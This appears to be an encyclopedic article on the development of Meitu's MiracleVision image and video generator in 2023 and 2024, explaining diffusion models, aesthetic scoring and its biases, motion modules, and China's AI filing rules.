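# Meitu's MiracleVision image and video model: development and releases, 2023–2024

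## Meitu and how image generators worked in 2023

MiracleVision (奇想智能, later also 奇想大模型) is a family of AI models that generate images and video. Its developer, Meitu, is a Chinese company whose photo-editing app of the same name had about 130 million monthly users at the end of 2022. Meitu launched the first version on 19 June 2023 and reached version 5.0 a year later. The model runs inside the company's own apps, and Meitu has promoted it from the start as having a sense of beauty. Most of the public information about it comes from Meitu itself.

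Wu Xinhong founded Meitu in Xiamen in 2008. Its first product, Meitu Xiuxiu, was a photo-retouching program for desktop computers, and a mobile version followed in 2011. According to a stockbroker's report, 张 (2025), in *美图公司*, the company then branched out into a short-video community, a line of Meitu phones, live streaming and an online cosmetics shop. Meitu listed in Hong Kong in 2016 and stopped making phones in 2018, when it licensed the brand to Xiaomi. After that it moved into skin-analysis devices and software for cosmetics shops, and it bought cryptocurrency. It began adding paid subscriptions to its apps in 2020 and held a launch event for imaging products in 2022, so its change of direction was somewhat more gradual than *美图“追风”AI* (2026) suggests. That article, in the business daily 北京商报, dates the turn to AI to 2023, when Wu came back, cut the marginal businesses and presented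 seven AI tools at once.

Meitu's 2022 accounts help explain why it would want its own model. According to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2022*, subscription revenue rose 57.4% to 782.2 million yuan, while online advertising revenue fell 22.2% to 596.0 million. In 2021, subscriptions had brought in 496.8 million and advertising 765.8 million. Fan (2023) reported in *Meitu mulls AI-based content biz, new growth points* that this was the first time subscriptions had brought in more than advertising. An app that depends on subscriptions needs a steady supply of features that people will pay for. Only 5.6 million of Meitu's 242.9 million monthly users subscribed, or 2.3%, compared with roughly 10% in one of its overseas apps. Meitu had also noticed that people who edit pictures for work pay more. Meitu Design Room, a tool for making posters, earned 60 to 70%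 more per subscriber than the apps people use for selfies.

AI's share of this growth is harder to determine. Shi (2023), in *Chinese Photo-Editing Site Meitu Soars After Unveiling New AI-Driven Products*, credits AI-generated content with lifting subscriptions in 2022, as does Meitu. But Meitu used that label loosely, applying it even to changing a hairstyle or straightening teeth. By its own account, the new generative features took off only in the fourth quarter, too late to explain most of a full year's growth. The subscriber counts are more consistent with a later effect, since Meitu gained about 1.1 million subscribers in the ten months to December 2022 and about 1.6 million in the next six.

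Meitu spent 586.4 million yuan on research and development in 2022, equal to 28% of its revenue and about half of its gross profit. This figure covers all of the company's development work, so it does not show how much MiracleVision cost. The spending was heavy for a company that had just made its first full-year profit since listing, 94.1 million yuan, helped by investment gains.

### What MT Lab had built before

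Meitu's research group, the Meitu Imaging & Vision Lab (MT Lab), dates from 2010. For most of its history it worked on pictures of people. The lab's website lists research areas including face detection, hair and skin segmentation, virtual makeup and body reshaping. It also lists "image aesthetics assessment", the field that includes MiracleVision's aesthetic scorer.

Anime Avatar, a feature from December 2018, shows how the lab's tools fitted together. It turned a user into a cartoon that copied the user's expressions in real time. According to Meitu (2018), one program located 118 key points on the face, another separated skin, hair and body from the background, and others classified the hairstyle, clothes and accessories. A generation model then mapped the real portrait to an anime one. The feature grew out of Hand-Drawn Selfie, which Meitu launched in January 2017 (the company later dated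 it to 2016), and Andy the ArtBot, which followed in November 2017. In its 2022 results release, Meitu (2023) reported 280 million uses of Andy within three months.

By late 2022 the Meitu app had AI Art, another tool for turning photographs of people into anime characters, and it topped app-store charts in several countries. In April 2023, two months before MiracleVision, the company exhibited a few generative features, including Smart Board, which was producing a million pictures a day according to Meitu's *In its 6th trip to the Digital China Summit & Exhibition* (2023). MT Lab therefore had long experience with faces and a large audience for stylized portraits before MiracleVision. However, many of its best-known tools started from a user's photograph, while a text-to-image model has to generate the whole picture, including everything besides faces.

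### From prompt to picture

*从感知到创造* (林 and 杨, 2023) reviewed four families of image generators: generative adversarial networks, variational autoencoders, flow models and diffusion models. Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and many of their competitors were diffusion models.

A diffusion model is a network that removes noise. To train one, developers take a picture x₀, mix it with random noise ε, and have the network predict the noise from the mixture. The mixture is

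x = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

where a runs from 1 (a clean picture) down to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). At a = 0.25, for instance, the picture is at half strength and the noise at 0.87. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise, over a very large number of pictures and at every level of a. The network also receives each picture's caption, so that it comes to associate words with the shapes and colors that the noise is hiding. Once it can do this, it can start from noise alone and work back to a picture that never existed.

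Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which the British company Stability AI released in July 2023, is a convenient example because its sizes are public. It works natively at 1024×1024 pixels, according to a Chinese tutorial, *【文生图】Stable Diffusion XL 1.0模型Full Fine-tuning指南(U-Net全参微调)*. Suppose a user types "a woman in a red silk dress under a street lamp".

The text encoder runs first. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then turns each token into a list of 2,048 numbers that reflects its meaning in context, so that "red" describes the dress and "street" describes the lamp.

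The generator builds the image in a compressed form called the latent. A 1024×1024 picture with three color channels consists of 3,145,728 numbers, and running a large network over all of them dozens of times would be slow and expensive. An autoencoder, a separate network that learns to compress pictures and restore them, replaces each block of 8×8 pixels with a single position holding four numbers. The latent therefore has 128×128 positions and 65,536 numbers, 1/48 as many as the picture. When a user starts from text, there is no picture to compress, so the program fills a latent of this size with random numbers.

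The program then removes the noise in repeated rounds using the U-Net, a convolutional network named for its shape. The U-Net shrinks the latent in stages from 128×128 to 64×64 and 32×32, where each position covers a wide area and the network can work on composition. It then enlarges the latent again, and direct links between the two halves of the network carry fine detail across. At several points, attention layers connect each position in the image to the tokens of the prompt, which lets the word "lamp" influence one region more than another. The U-Net predicts the noise, and the program subtracts a portion of it and runs the U-Net again on the result. This typically takes twenty to fifty rounds, with the layout settled in the first ones and the texture of the silk in the later ones.

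Most systems also push the image toward the prompt. In each round the U-Net makes one prediction with the text and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

prediction = without + w · (with − without)

If the two values at some position are 0.26 and 0.20 and w is 7, the program uses 0.20 + 7 × 0.06 = 0.62. A higher w makes pictures follow the prompt more closely but reduces their variety and, past a certain point, makes their colors harsh.

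In the last step, the autoencoder's decoder expands the finished latent into an image of 1024×1024 pixels. Compression tends to distort small faces, which matters to a company like Meitu. A face 80 pixels wide in a crowd covers only ten positions across in the latent, while a face in a close-up covers enough to look fine.

The same system can restyle a photograph. The program compresses the photograph into a latent, adds a moderate amount of noise, and then has the U-Net remove the noise, guided by a prompt such as "anime character". Adding more noise allows larger changes but preserves less of the person's appearance.

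### Fine-tuning and add-on models

Training such a model from scratch takes an enormous number of captioned pictures and a great deal of computing. Adapting a finished one takes far less of both. In full fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a narrower collection and update every weight in the U-Net, which produces a complete new model several gigabytes in size. The SDXL tutorial uses poster generation as its example and suggests, among other public data, an Alibaba set of 114,009 records of e-commerce posters.

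The popular alternative in 2023 was LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to add to them. If W is a weight matrix in the network, LoRA replaces it with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. A 1280×1280 matrix holds 1,638,400 weights. With a thickness, or rank, of 8, B and A together hold 20,480, one eightieth as many. Users can share the correction as a small file and swap it for others on the same base model, so a watercolor style and a product-photo style don't each need a copy of the whole generator.

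LoRA needs very few images. *MegaPortrait* (2024), a project on personalized portraits, trained a LoRA add-on on 10 to 13 photographs to teach Stable Diffusion 1.5 a particular person's appearance. The researchers trained for 1,500 steps on a single graphics card, one picture at a time, so the model went over each photograph more than a hundred times. This repetition is also a weakness of the method, because the add-on can reproduce the poses and lighting of its few examples along with the face or style.

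LoRA's low training and storage requirements make Meitu's plans for a "model ecosystem" plausible. At the launch in June 2023, as Meitu (2023) reported, Wu argued that a good large model depends on the continuing participation of creators and developers, and he promised to organize the training, distribution and commercialization of models. Version 4.0 added a store for user-made models that December. Meitu did not name LoRA in either announcement. Still, a service that lets ordinary designers train their own styles almost has to use small add-ons like LoRA, because training and storing a full copy of the model for every user would cost too much.

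### The market in mid-2023

When MiracleVision appeared, the two most discussed image generators were both foreign. Midjourney, from a small American company, was a closed model that people subscribed to and used through the chat app Discord. Stable Diffusion had been open since August 2022, so anyone could download it, run it on a home computer and fine-tune it, and many people did, in China as elsewhere. Chinese companies were meanwhile announcing "large models" (大模型) in quick succession, including Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen in April. The label covered both chatbots and image generators, so it gave buyers little idea of what a product could do. 德勤中国's *中国TMT行业投融资趋势展望* (2023), a review of the first half of the year by Deloitte's Chinese firm, describes AI as the sector that rose while total investment in technology, media and telecoms fell sharply.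 In a survey that Meitu (2023) and the design community Zcool published that December, overseas AI tools were still used far more than domestic ones.

### What Meitu has disclosed

Which of these techniques MiracleVision uses mostly has to be inferred. Searches of the research literature and the web found no technical report, parameter count or description of the training data for any version from 1.0 to 5.0.

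Meitu's announcements contain a few technical terms and hardly any figures. For the first version, the company mentioned a machine-learning system that rates the model's output for beauty. For version 3.0, Meitu (2023) listed features and relayed Wu's remark that AI, like a human student, learns to draw by studying many styles, but did not identify the pictures the model had studied. Version 4.0 came with a "motion module" for video and a "high-quality video dataset" of unstated size and origin. Meitu (2024) wrote that version 5.0 used the company's own diffusion transformer architecture and had more parameters than before, but did not say how many. For V6, Meitu (2026) named a mixture-of-experts architecture but gave no size.

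The survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) lists parameter counts for image generators of the period, ranging from 370 million for VQ-Diffusion to 24 billion for Baidu's ERNIE-ViLG 2.0. Meitu disclosed less than these developers did, so MiracleVision's parameter count could fall inside or outside that range.

MT Lab had published 48 papers by the end of 2023, according to Meitu (2024), and 网易's *11篇顶会论文之外，美图影像研究院做了一件事* (2026) reports 11 more that leading conferences accepted in 2026. These include a method for editing a whole video from one altered frame and another for relighting portraits. This work is evidence of the lab's competence in editing, but it does not document the generator.

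Versions 1.0 to 4.0 were probably latent diffusion models with a U-Net, because that was the standard design of the time and Meitu presented the diffusion transformer as new in version 5.0. It is less clear from Meitu's announcements whether the company trained the first version from scratch or fine-tuned open weights such as Stable Diffusion's. Meitu calls MiracleVision "self-developed", which would fit a model trained from scratch but could also, read generously, fit a fine-tuned one.

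## The June 2023 launch, aesthetic scoring and version 3.0

Meitu presented MiracleVision on 19 June 2023 at its second Image Festival, together with six other products. WHEE made images, Action made videos of a person talking to the camera, DreamAvatar made digital humans, and WinkStudio edited video on desktop computers. The other two were a new version of Meitu Design Room and an assistant called RoboNeo. In Meitu's plan, MiracleVision was the bottom layer and supplied AI functions to the whole product line. The company wanted to move from selfies and social posts into commercial work. DreamAvatar did not open to users until the end of August.

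Meitu called MiracleVision the first large Chinese vision model with a sense of aesthetics. It said the model was strong in Asian portrait photography, traditional styles and commercial design. The claim about portraits is plausible given MT Lab's history, but Meitu offered no comparison with other generators in any of these areas.

The word "first" is accurate only in a narrow sense. Stability AI had already trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures selected by an aesthetic scorer. In April 2023, two months before the launch, researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI published a scorer called ImageReward and used it to fine-tune Stable Diffusion. Meitu may still have been the first Chinese company to build such a system into its own generator.

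### How a scorer learns from people

One widely used scorer comes from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets. LAION started from 5,000 pictures that people had rated from 1 to 10 by how much they liked them. CLIP, a network from OpenAI, first turns each picture into a list of numbers that reflects its content and style. The scorer then multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results.

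Suppose the list has only two numbers, 0.8 and 0.3, with weights of 4 and 2 and a constant of 2. The predicted rating is

4 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.3 + 2 = 5.8

If people gave the picture a 7, the prediction is 1.2 too low. Training then raises the weights slightly, say to 4.19 and 2.07, and the constant to 2.24, which brings the prediction to 6.2. After many such corrections, the scorer can rate pictures that nobody has rated.

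Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, used rankings instead of ratings. Their annotators put four to nine pictures made from the same prompt in order of preference, which yielded 136,892 pairs with a better and a worse picture. For each pair, training tries to reduce

loss = −log σ(better − worse)

where "better" and "worse" stand for the scores of the two pictures and σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the better picture scores 1.2 and the worse one 0.4, the probability is 0.69 and the loss 0.37. With the scores the wrong way round, the loss is 1.17, and the correction is larger. ImageReward also reads the prompt, so its score covers how well a picture matches the request as well as how good it looks.

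People disagree about which pictures are better, which limits how closely any scorer can match their choices. In a check on 40 prompts, two annotators chose the same picture from a pair 65.3% of the time. ImageReward matched the human choice in 65.1% of its test pairs and LAION's scorer did so in 57.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Using the scores

Developers can apply a scorer before, during or after the training of a generator. Take three pictures that score 7.1, 5.8 and 4.9.

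Before training, a developer can filter the training data by aesthetic score. A threshold of 6.5 keeps the first picture and discards the other two. LAION published sets of pictures filtered this way. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reports about 1.2 billion pictures at a threshold of 4.5 and about 625,000 at 6.5. The generator learns from the better-looking sample without receiving the scores.

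During fine-tuning, the score can act as a reward. If the generator produced the picture that scored 5.8, the training procedure changes its weights so that a similar attempt would score slightly higher. Xu and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They stopped the noise removal at a random point in the last ten of its 40 rounds, because earlier pictures were too unclear for the score to mean much, then estimated the finished picture and scored the estimate. They also continued ordinary training on captioned pictures so that the generator would not be trained only to raise its score. Human judges preferred the fine-tuned model's pictures to the original's in 58.8% of comparisons on real users' prompts.

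Once the generator is trained, a service can produce several pictures for each prompt and show the user only the highest-scoring one. This requires no further training, but the service pays to generate pictures that nobody sees. Xu and colleagues tested this method with 9, 25 and 64 pictures per prompt. On average, judges preferred ImageReward's selections to random ones 77.1% of the time, and to those of LAION's scorer 69.8% of the time.

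### What Meitu has disclosed about its own scorer

At the launch, Wu said the system that rates MiracleVision's output also keeps improving the model's understanding of aesthetics. WaytoAGI's *Meitu's Vincent Graphics and Vincent Video*, a directory entry, repeats this almost word for word. His description suggests some form of training on scored output. Meitu could have used the score as a reward, as in ImageReward, or generated many pictures, kept the best and trained on those.

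Neither method improves a model without limit. Xu and colleagues tested RAFT, a published version of the generate-and-keep method, over three rounds. Its win rate against the original Stable Diffusion fell from 49.9% after the first round to 30.9% and then 21.0%, which they attributed to overfitting. If Meitu worked this way, it would have needed new pictures or human checks as training went on.

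Meitu did not say whether it had also scored the pictures it originally trained on, or whether WHEE uses the scores to rank its results before showing them. It also did not say who the raters were, how many there were, or what it asked them.

Meitu said in its launch announcement that artists and designers took part in the model's development, but it did not describe their work. Its executives gave more detail in 2026. 申思琦 (2026), in *美图的AI生意，开始走向交付*, quotes the head of Meitu's design center, which employs more than 200 people, as saying that designers there first make samples for the AI and teach it with pictures they consider good, then feed users' reactions back into training. In the podcast interview *From Beauty Apps to AI Agents*, by Differentiated Understanding, chief financial officer Gary Ngan said that designers steer the fine-tuning at several points and set the standard for each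 type of customer. They check, for example, whether the lighting is realistic and the color suits the product. Meitu also tracks which pictures users save, edit or throw away.

In effect, the designers filter the training data by hand, and the users supply ratings without being asked. Both accounts come from Meitu and describe its practice three years after the launch, so they are weak evidence about version 1.0. The interview also bears on the term "self-developed", because the host remarked that Meitu builds on various open-source models as well as fine-tuning its own, and Ngan did not dispute it. This makes it more likely that Meitu's current models include fine-tuned open weights, but it does not establish whether the company used them in 2023.

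### Whose taste a scorer learns

One objection to aesthetic scoring is that it treats the raters' taste as a measure of quality, and the evidence from LAION's scorer supports this. Taylor and colleagues traced about 60% of its training pictures to an English-language photography contest site. Most of the rest came from a set rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, with the 50 most active supplying 87.4% of the ratings. LAION's founder chose how to combine the sources based on what looked best to him.

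The researchers then ran the scorer on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5, all of them by Western or Japanese artists. In a second collection, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of Paris street scenes, reached that score, but only one of 762 by Picasso did. No Chinese work in the museum's collection reached 6.5, which is a good reason for a company that wants to be strong in traditional Chinese styles to recruit its own raters.

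Faces matter more to Meitu's business, and raters' bias is harder to avoid when they judge faces. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. The participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. They tended to rank the face they found more attractive as the better image, even when comparing two real photographs. The effect was stronger when the researchers asked about aesthetic preference than about image quality.

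Scoring models develop the same tendency. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and found that attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of the five preference models they tested, reaching 0.68 in one. For ImageReward the correlation was only 0.30, possibly because its annotators were told to judge accuracy and fidelity rather than taste. LAION's scorer showed no clear pattern.

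Using such a scorer as a reward changes what a generator draws. After fine-tuning with this reward, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced faces that were more attractive, younger and more often female. In another test, the researchers asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise to raise the score. Average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the optimization overrode the prompt. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that optimizing pictures of varied people against ImageReward or another scorer, HPS, made them converge on White faces. ImageReward came from researchers in China, so building a scorer there does not by itself keep Asian portraits from shifting this way.

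Some findings of bias are weaker than they appear. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) lightened and darkened skin in both AI-generated and real faces. On the generated faces, LAION's scorer strongly favored darker skin. On 210 real photographs, the effect shrank to less than a sixth of that size and reversed, and the unaltered version scored at or near the top. The scorer was mostly penalizing the alteration. However, the study covers skin lightness, not attractiveness or ethnicity as a whole, and Mannering and colleagues also found their effect in real photographs.

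No one outside Meitu has examined MiracleVision's scorer, so how far any of this applies to it is unknown. The risk is probably higher than for ImageReward, because Meitu's business gives it good reason to ask raters about beauty, and people who retouch selfies are likely to save the flattering version. Ngan accepts that taste varies, and said that "handsome", for example, means different things in the United States and Asia. In 2026, Meitu responded by setting separate standards for different uses. Its retouching app Picchi goes further and learns one person's taste from three to five sets of photographs from before and after editing.

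### Version 3.0

Meitu released version 3.0 at its fifteenth anniversary party on 9 October 2023. The model had launched 112 days earlier. A search found no announcement of a version 2.0, and Meitu did not mention one in October. Wu said that the model had progressed from basic artistic skills to realistic and intricate detail. For comparison, he showed an old painting of his own.

The new version made prompts easier to write. When a user typed a few words, its keyword association feature added suitable terms for lighting, texture, style and image quality. "A cat by a window" might become "a cat by a window, soft side light, fine fur, film photograph". Meitu did not explain how this works, but a program can do this by rewriting the prompt before it reaches the text encoder. The model also recognized photographers' terms such as "medium close-up" and "backlighting", which matter to professionals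 who need a particular shot.

Other features changed existing pictures. Local editing redraws a selected area, and image expansion continues a picture beyond its edges. In a latent diffusion model, both usually use the same method. The program fills the area to be drawn with noise and removes the noise in rounds, resetting everything outside that area to the original each round so that the new part fits its surroundings. Making a picture 256 pixels wider, for instance, adds 32 columns of noise to the latent. Version 3.0 could also add detail and improve clarity and color.

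Meitu aimed the model at five industries: e-commerce, advertising, games, animation, and film and television. It was supposed to help online shops with initial sketches, coloring, product photographs and virtual try-on. Game studios were to use it for scenes, characters, props and interfaces, and animators for storyboards and for filling in frames between drawings. The announcement named no customers in these industries. Wu said that fitting such models into working routines was still at an early stage.

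WHEE had generated more than 5.5 million "effects" by then. That averages about 49,000 a day over the 112 days since the launch, roughly a twentieth of the million pictures a day that Meitu had reported for Smart Board in April. The two figures may not count the same thing, but WHEE was clearly not yet a mass product. Meitu gave no user count for WHEE, although it reported more than 350,000 monthly users for Action.

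Wu expected vision models to spread in three stages: exploration before 2024, fast development in 2024 and 2025, and maturity from 2026 to 2030. He said the obstacles were the quality of the results, integration into workflows, and making money. His forecast is hard to judge because he did not define maturity. There was some progress on making money by June 2026, when, according to 申思琦, at least some Design Room customers were spending 10,000 yuan or more a month on AI credits.

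### Press coverage and the lack of tests

Coverage of both releases consisted largely of Meitu's own statements. *Meitu releases new AI-powered tools* (Fan, 2023), a *China Daily* report on the June event, relayed Wu's remarks and the subscriber figures without naming MiracleVision. In October, *Meitu unveils MiracleVision 3.0 AI model for content creation* (Fan, 2023) named the model but again relayed the company's description and Wu's forecast. The technology site IT House covered version 3.0 the next day, and php.cn reposted its report as *Meitu launches 'self-developed AI visual model” 3.0* (2023), under a headline that uses the word "claims" to attribute the promised uses to Meitu.

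The financial press was more interested in earnings. Finet (2023), a Hong Kong outlet, placed Meitu in the "hundred-model battle" among Chinese developers and called it one of the few companies making money from generative AI. Meitu's shares rose 18.85% on 29 August, after half-year results that Wu attributed in part to AI-generated content. The results covered January to June, so MiracleVision, launched eleven days before the period ended, can have contributed very little.

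Searches found no hands-on tests of versions 1.0 to 3.0 by journalists or researchers. HKU Business School (2025) evaluated 15 text-to-image models in March 2025, but MiracleVision was not among them. Nine of the 15 came from Chinese developers, including Baidu, Tencent and the phone maker Vivo, according to the school's *Text-to-Image Models*.

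## Version 4.0, December 2023: design tools, video and opening to the public

Meitu released version 4.0 on 5 December 2023, eight weeks after version 3.0, at a conference it ran with Zcool in Xiamen. The new version had four functions for designers (vector graphics, text effects, "smart layering" and "smart typesetting") and four for video. Meitu did not explain how the design functions work. For video, it mentioned only a motion module and a "high-quality video dataset".

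### Four design functions

An image generator produces a flat picture, but designers usually need a file whose parts they can still change. The survey that Meitu and Zcool presented in Xiamen listed imprecision and imperfect results among the problems of AI design tools, and found that designers still needed traditional software to finish a project. The four design functions all deal with this final stage.

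A vector file describes shapes instead of pixels. It stores a curve as a few points, and a program calculates the rest. The usual formula, for a cubic Bézier curve, is

B(t) = (1 − t)³P₀ + 3(1 − t)²tP₁ + 3(1 − t)t²P₂ + t³P₃

where P₀ and P₃ are the ends of the curve, P₁ and P₂ determine how it bends, and t runs from 0 to 1. To print a logo at ten times the size, the program multiplies the coordinates by ten, and the edges stay sharp. A flat picture enlarged tenfold needs 100 times as many pixels, and software has to guess 99 of every 100. One way to get a vector file from a generated picture is to trace it, which means grouping pixels of similar color and fitting curves around each group. Soft shadows and slight changes of color make this difficult, because tracing turns them into hundreds of small shapes that a designer then has to clean up.

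Text effects are decorated letters, such as letters made of ice or flowers. An image generator draws a character as it would any other shape, so it may get the strokes wrong. In Chinese, a single stroke can change the word, as in 大 ("big"), 太 ("too") and 犬 ("dog"). A character 64 pixels wide is only eight positions wide in a typical latent, so a small dot may take up less than one. A program can avoid the problem by drawing the word in an ordinary font and having the generator decorate it within that outline. Meitu did not say whether it did this. Generators that draw the text themselves took longer to become reliable. In March 2025, OpenAI's *推出 4o 图像生成* (2025) described practical images such as logos and diagrams as a weakness of existing models. That June, *Imagen 4 is now available in the Gemini API* (Fortin, Vernade and Odoom, 2025) still advertised better text than Google's earlier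 models produced.

Layering splits a picture into parts, such as a person and a background, that a designer can move separately. Each visible color C is a mixture of the foreground F and the background B:

C = αF + (1 − α)B

Here α is the opacity of the foreground, from 0 to 1. The picture supplies three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, but there are seven unknowns: three for F, three for B, and α. A gray pixel at the edge of someone's hair could be solid gray, or black hair half covering a white wall. Where the person is fully opaque, the picture contains no information about the background, so the program has to invent it. MT Lab's long experience in separating hair and skin from backgrounds would have helped with the edges. By May 2024, Meitu's app on Microsoft's store let users move and resize parts of a picture "after layering", so the function had reached the public in some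 form, although the app's listing does not mention MiracleVision.

Typesetting involves choosing where the words go, how large they are and where each line breaks. An image generator can draw a poster with a headline, but the headline is then part of the picture. To change a price from 99 to 89 yuan, a shop has to redraw that area, which may then not match the rest. A useful typesetting tool must keep the text editable and give each block a position and size. It must also recognize what is in the picture, so that the price does not cover a face. The simplest solution is probably to generate the picture first, find the empty areas, and have an ordinary layout program place the text there.

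### How a motion module works

Version 4.0 had four video functions. Text-to-video makes a clip from a prompt, photo-to-video animates an existing picture, and camera movements let a user ask for a zoom or a pan. Video-to-video redraws a clip, for instance as a cartoon, which a program can do in much the same way as it restyles a photograph.

An image generator that draws 16 frames from one prompt produces 16 different pictures. A motion module makes it draw the frames together. Meitu has not published the design of its module, but describes it as built into an image generator and trained on video, which matches a published method called AnimateDiff. Meitu may have used a different method, since several research groups were extending image generators in similar ways.

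*AnimateDiff* (Guo, Yang et al., 2023) builds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and keeps its weights fixed to preserve image quality. Frames from WebVid-10M, its public video training set, tend to look worse than the pictures that image generators learn from, and many have watermarks. The researchers therefore trained a small LoRA add-on on single frames to absorb these flaws, then removed or weakened it when generating clips. Meitu's emphasis on high-quality video suggests that it faced the same problem and dealt with it at least partly by choosing better data.

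Next, the researchers inserted the motion module into the U-Net. The original image layers still process each frame separately, as if it were an unrelated picture. The motion module then regroups the data by position. It takes the top-left position from all 16 frames and treats these as one sequence, and does the same for every other position. Within each sequence, it compares the frames and mixes information between them:

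output = softmax(QKᵀ / √c) · V

Q and K are the versions of the data that the module compares, V is the version it mixes, and c is the length of the list of numbers for each frame. Softmax turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose one position has the values 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3 in three successive frames, which would look like a flicker. If the middle frame's scores are 0, 0.69 and 0, the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the mixture is 0.525, which is much closer than 0.8 to the values in the neighboring frames. The module adds a processed version of this mixture to the frame's original data. It also gives each frame a code for its place in the clip, because it could not otherwise distinguish a car driving forward from a car reversing.

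Training worked much as it does for pictures, except that the researchers used all the frames of a real clip at once and adjusted only the motion module's weights. They set the module's output to zero at the start, so the network began as an ordinary image generator and then learned motion.

Camera movements needed another add-on, which the researchers trained on 20 to 50 clips in one or two hours. They made examples of zooming in by cropping each successive frame of ordinary videos a little more tightly. Quality fell markedly when they used only five clips.

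In a user study of three methods, participants ranked AnimateDiff's clips the smoothest, with an average of 2.83 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 1.62 and 1.56 for the others. AnimateDiff barely led in matching the prompt, with 2.21 to the runner-up's 2.18.

*AnimateZero* (2023) explains that users can replace the image layers with a fine-tuned model in another style because the image and motion layers remain separate. If Meitu's module has the same structure, it could also animate images from the user-made models in the store that opened with version 4.0.

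### Short clips, small movements and the 4K claim

Comparing each position only with itself across frames saves much computing. A 512×512 picture has a 64×64 latent, or 4,096 positions. With 16 frames, the module makes 256 comparisons per position, about a million in all. Comparing every position in every frame with every other would take about 4.3 billion.

This is a drawback when objects move. If a hand is on the left of the picture in the first frame and on the right in the tenth, the module never directly compares the two. Other layers have to connect them, especially the coarse levels of the U-Net, where each position covers a wide area. This works well enough for hair in the wind or a slow zoom, where most things stay near where they started. When a person runs across the picture or turns around, the face and clothes are more likely to change from frame to frame.

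Memory also limits clip length, because the network processes all the frames together and each additional frame takes more memory. In addition, the module has learned to order only as many frames as its training clips contained. The sample clips from Guo and colleagues last two seconds, with 16 frames at eight frames a second. A service can produce a longer video by starting a new clip from the last frame of the previous one, but small errors then accumulate. Meitu did not give a clip length or frame rate for version 4.0, and it changed the architecture in version 5.0 six months later.

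It did give a resolution, "up to 4K", without saying whether the model generates video at that size or enlarges it afterwards. With the usual compression, the latent of a 4K frame (3840×2160 pixels) has 129,600 positions, about 32 times as many as that of a 512×512 frame. Attention layers that compare every position within a frame with every other would therefore need about 1,000 times as many comparisons to generate 4K directly. Even 512×512 video took a lot of memory at the time. The documentation of MMagic, an open-source toolkit that includes AnimateDiff, recommends a software library that saves about 20 gigabytes of memory at that size.

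Meitu almost certainly generated frames smaller than 4K and enlarged them with a separate program. Version 3.0 could already add detail to still pictures and make them clearer. If the original frames were 1024×576, for example, a 4K version would have 14 times as many pixels, and the enlarging program would have supplied most of them. The result may look sharp on a large screen, but its resolution is a poor measure of how much detail the video model can produce.

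### The API, the apps and the filing

Meitu opened a commercial API on the day of the release, which let other companies' software use MiracleVision. It also launched a mobile version of WHEE. Meitu planned to add version 4.0 to the Meitu app, BeautyCam, the video editor Wink, WHEE and Meitu Design Room (X-Design in English) from January 2024. The company, which had named no business customers in October, now named four, including the shopping platforms Weidian and Shihuo. It said that MiracleVision had served 1.745 million e-commerce users.

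According to Meitu, the model was available in all of its products by March 2024. Business customers could also build it into their own apps, subscribe to finished tools or have a model trained for them. Liao (2024) repeated this account in *Meitu Achieves a Net Profit of CNY 370 Million in 2023*. It is uncertain how much of the account refers to the new generator. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese selfie app Meitu finds its footing* lists facial adjustments and virtual makeup among the features MiracleVision powers, but Meitu's apps had already offered virtual makeup for years. Design Room's revenue more than tripled in 2023 to over 100 million yuan, but version 4.0 came too late in the year to explain the increase.

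China's interim measures on generative AI, the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). The measures don't define this phrase, and two lawyers, 解石坡 and 赵攀 (2023), advised reading it broadly in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. They noted that providing a service through an API also counts. For a large model, the developer submits a safety report, its data-labeling rules, a list of blocked keywords and test accounts, according to the city of Guangzhou's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. The provincial internet regulator tests the model, and the national regulator reviews it again before issuing a filing number. Companies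 that only use a filed model through its API complete a simpler registration without a safety report, so a filing also makes an API easier to sell.

By Meitu's own account, MiracleVision was registered in January 2024, the month the rollout was due to begin. The regulator published its list of filed services, with names and numbers, on 2 April 2024, according to DataGuidance's *China* (2024). Meitu's date would put MiracleVision about five months behind the first approved group, which included Baidu, SenseTime and Zhipu, according to TechNode's *China now has over 180 LLMs approved for general use* (2024). The annual totals in MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) imply that 64 services had completed the process before 2024. WHEE had been generating images for users since 2023, and the API also opened before January, but it is unclear whether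 an earlier algorithm filing covered them before the registration.

### Awards without published tests

MiracleVision received two distinctions that December, both known mainly through Meitu's announcements. On 2 December it won an EDGE Award for "Innovative Application of Large Models", as did models from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei Cloud. Meitu (2023) said that the award assessed how well vision models work in practice, but did not name the organizer or describe any test. Version 4.0 came three days later, so the award can only have concerned earlier versions. The same announcement lists version 2.0, which is hard to trace, among them.

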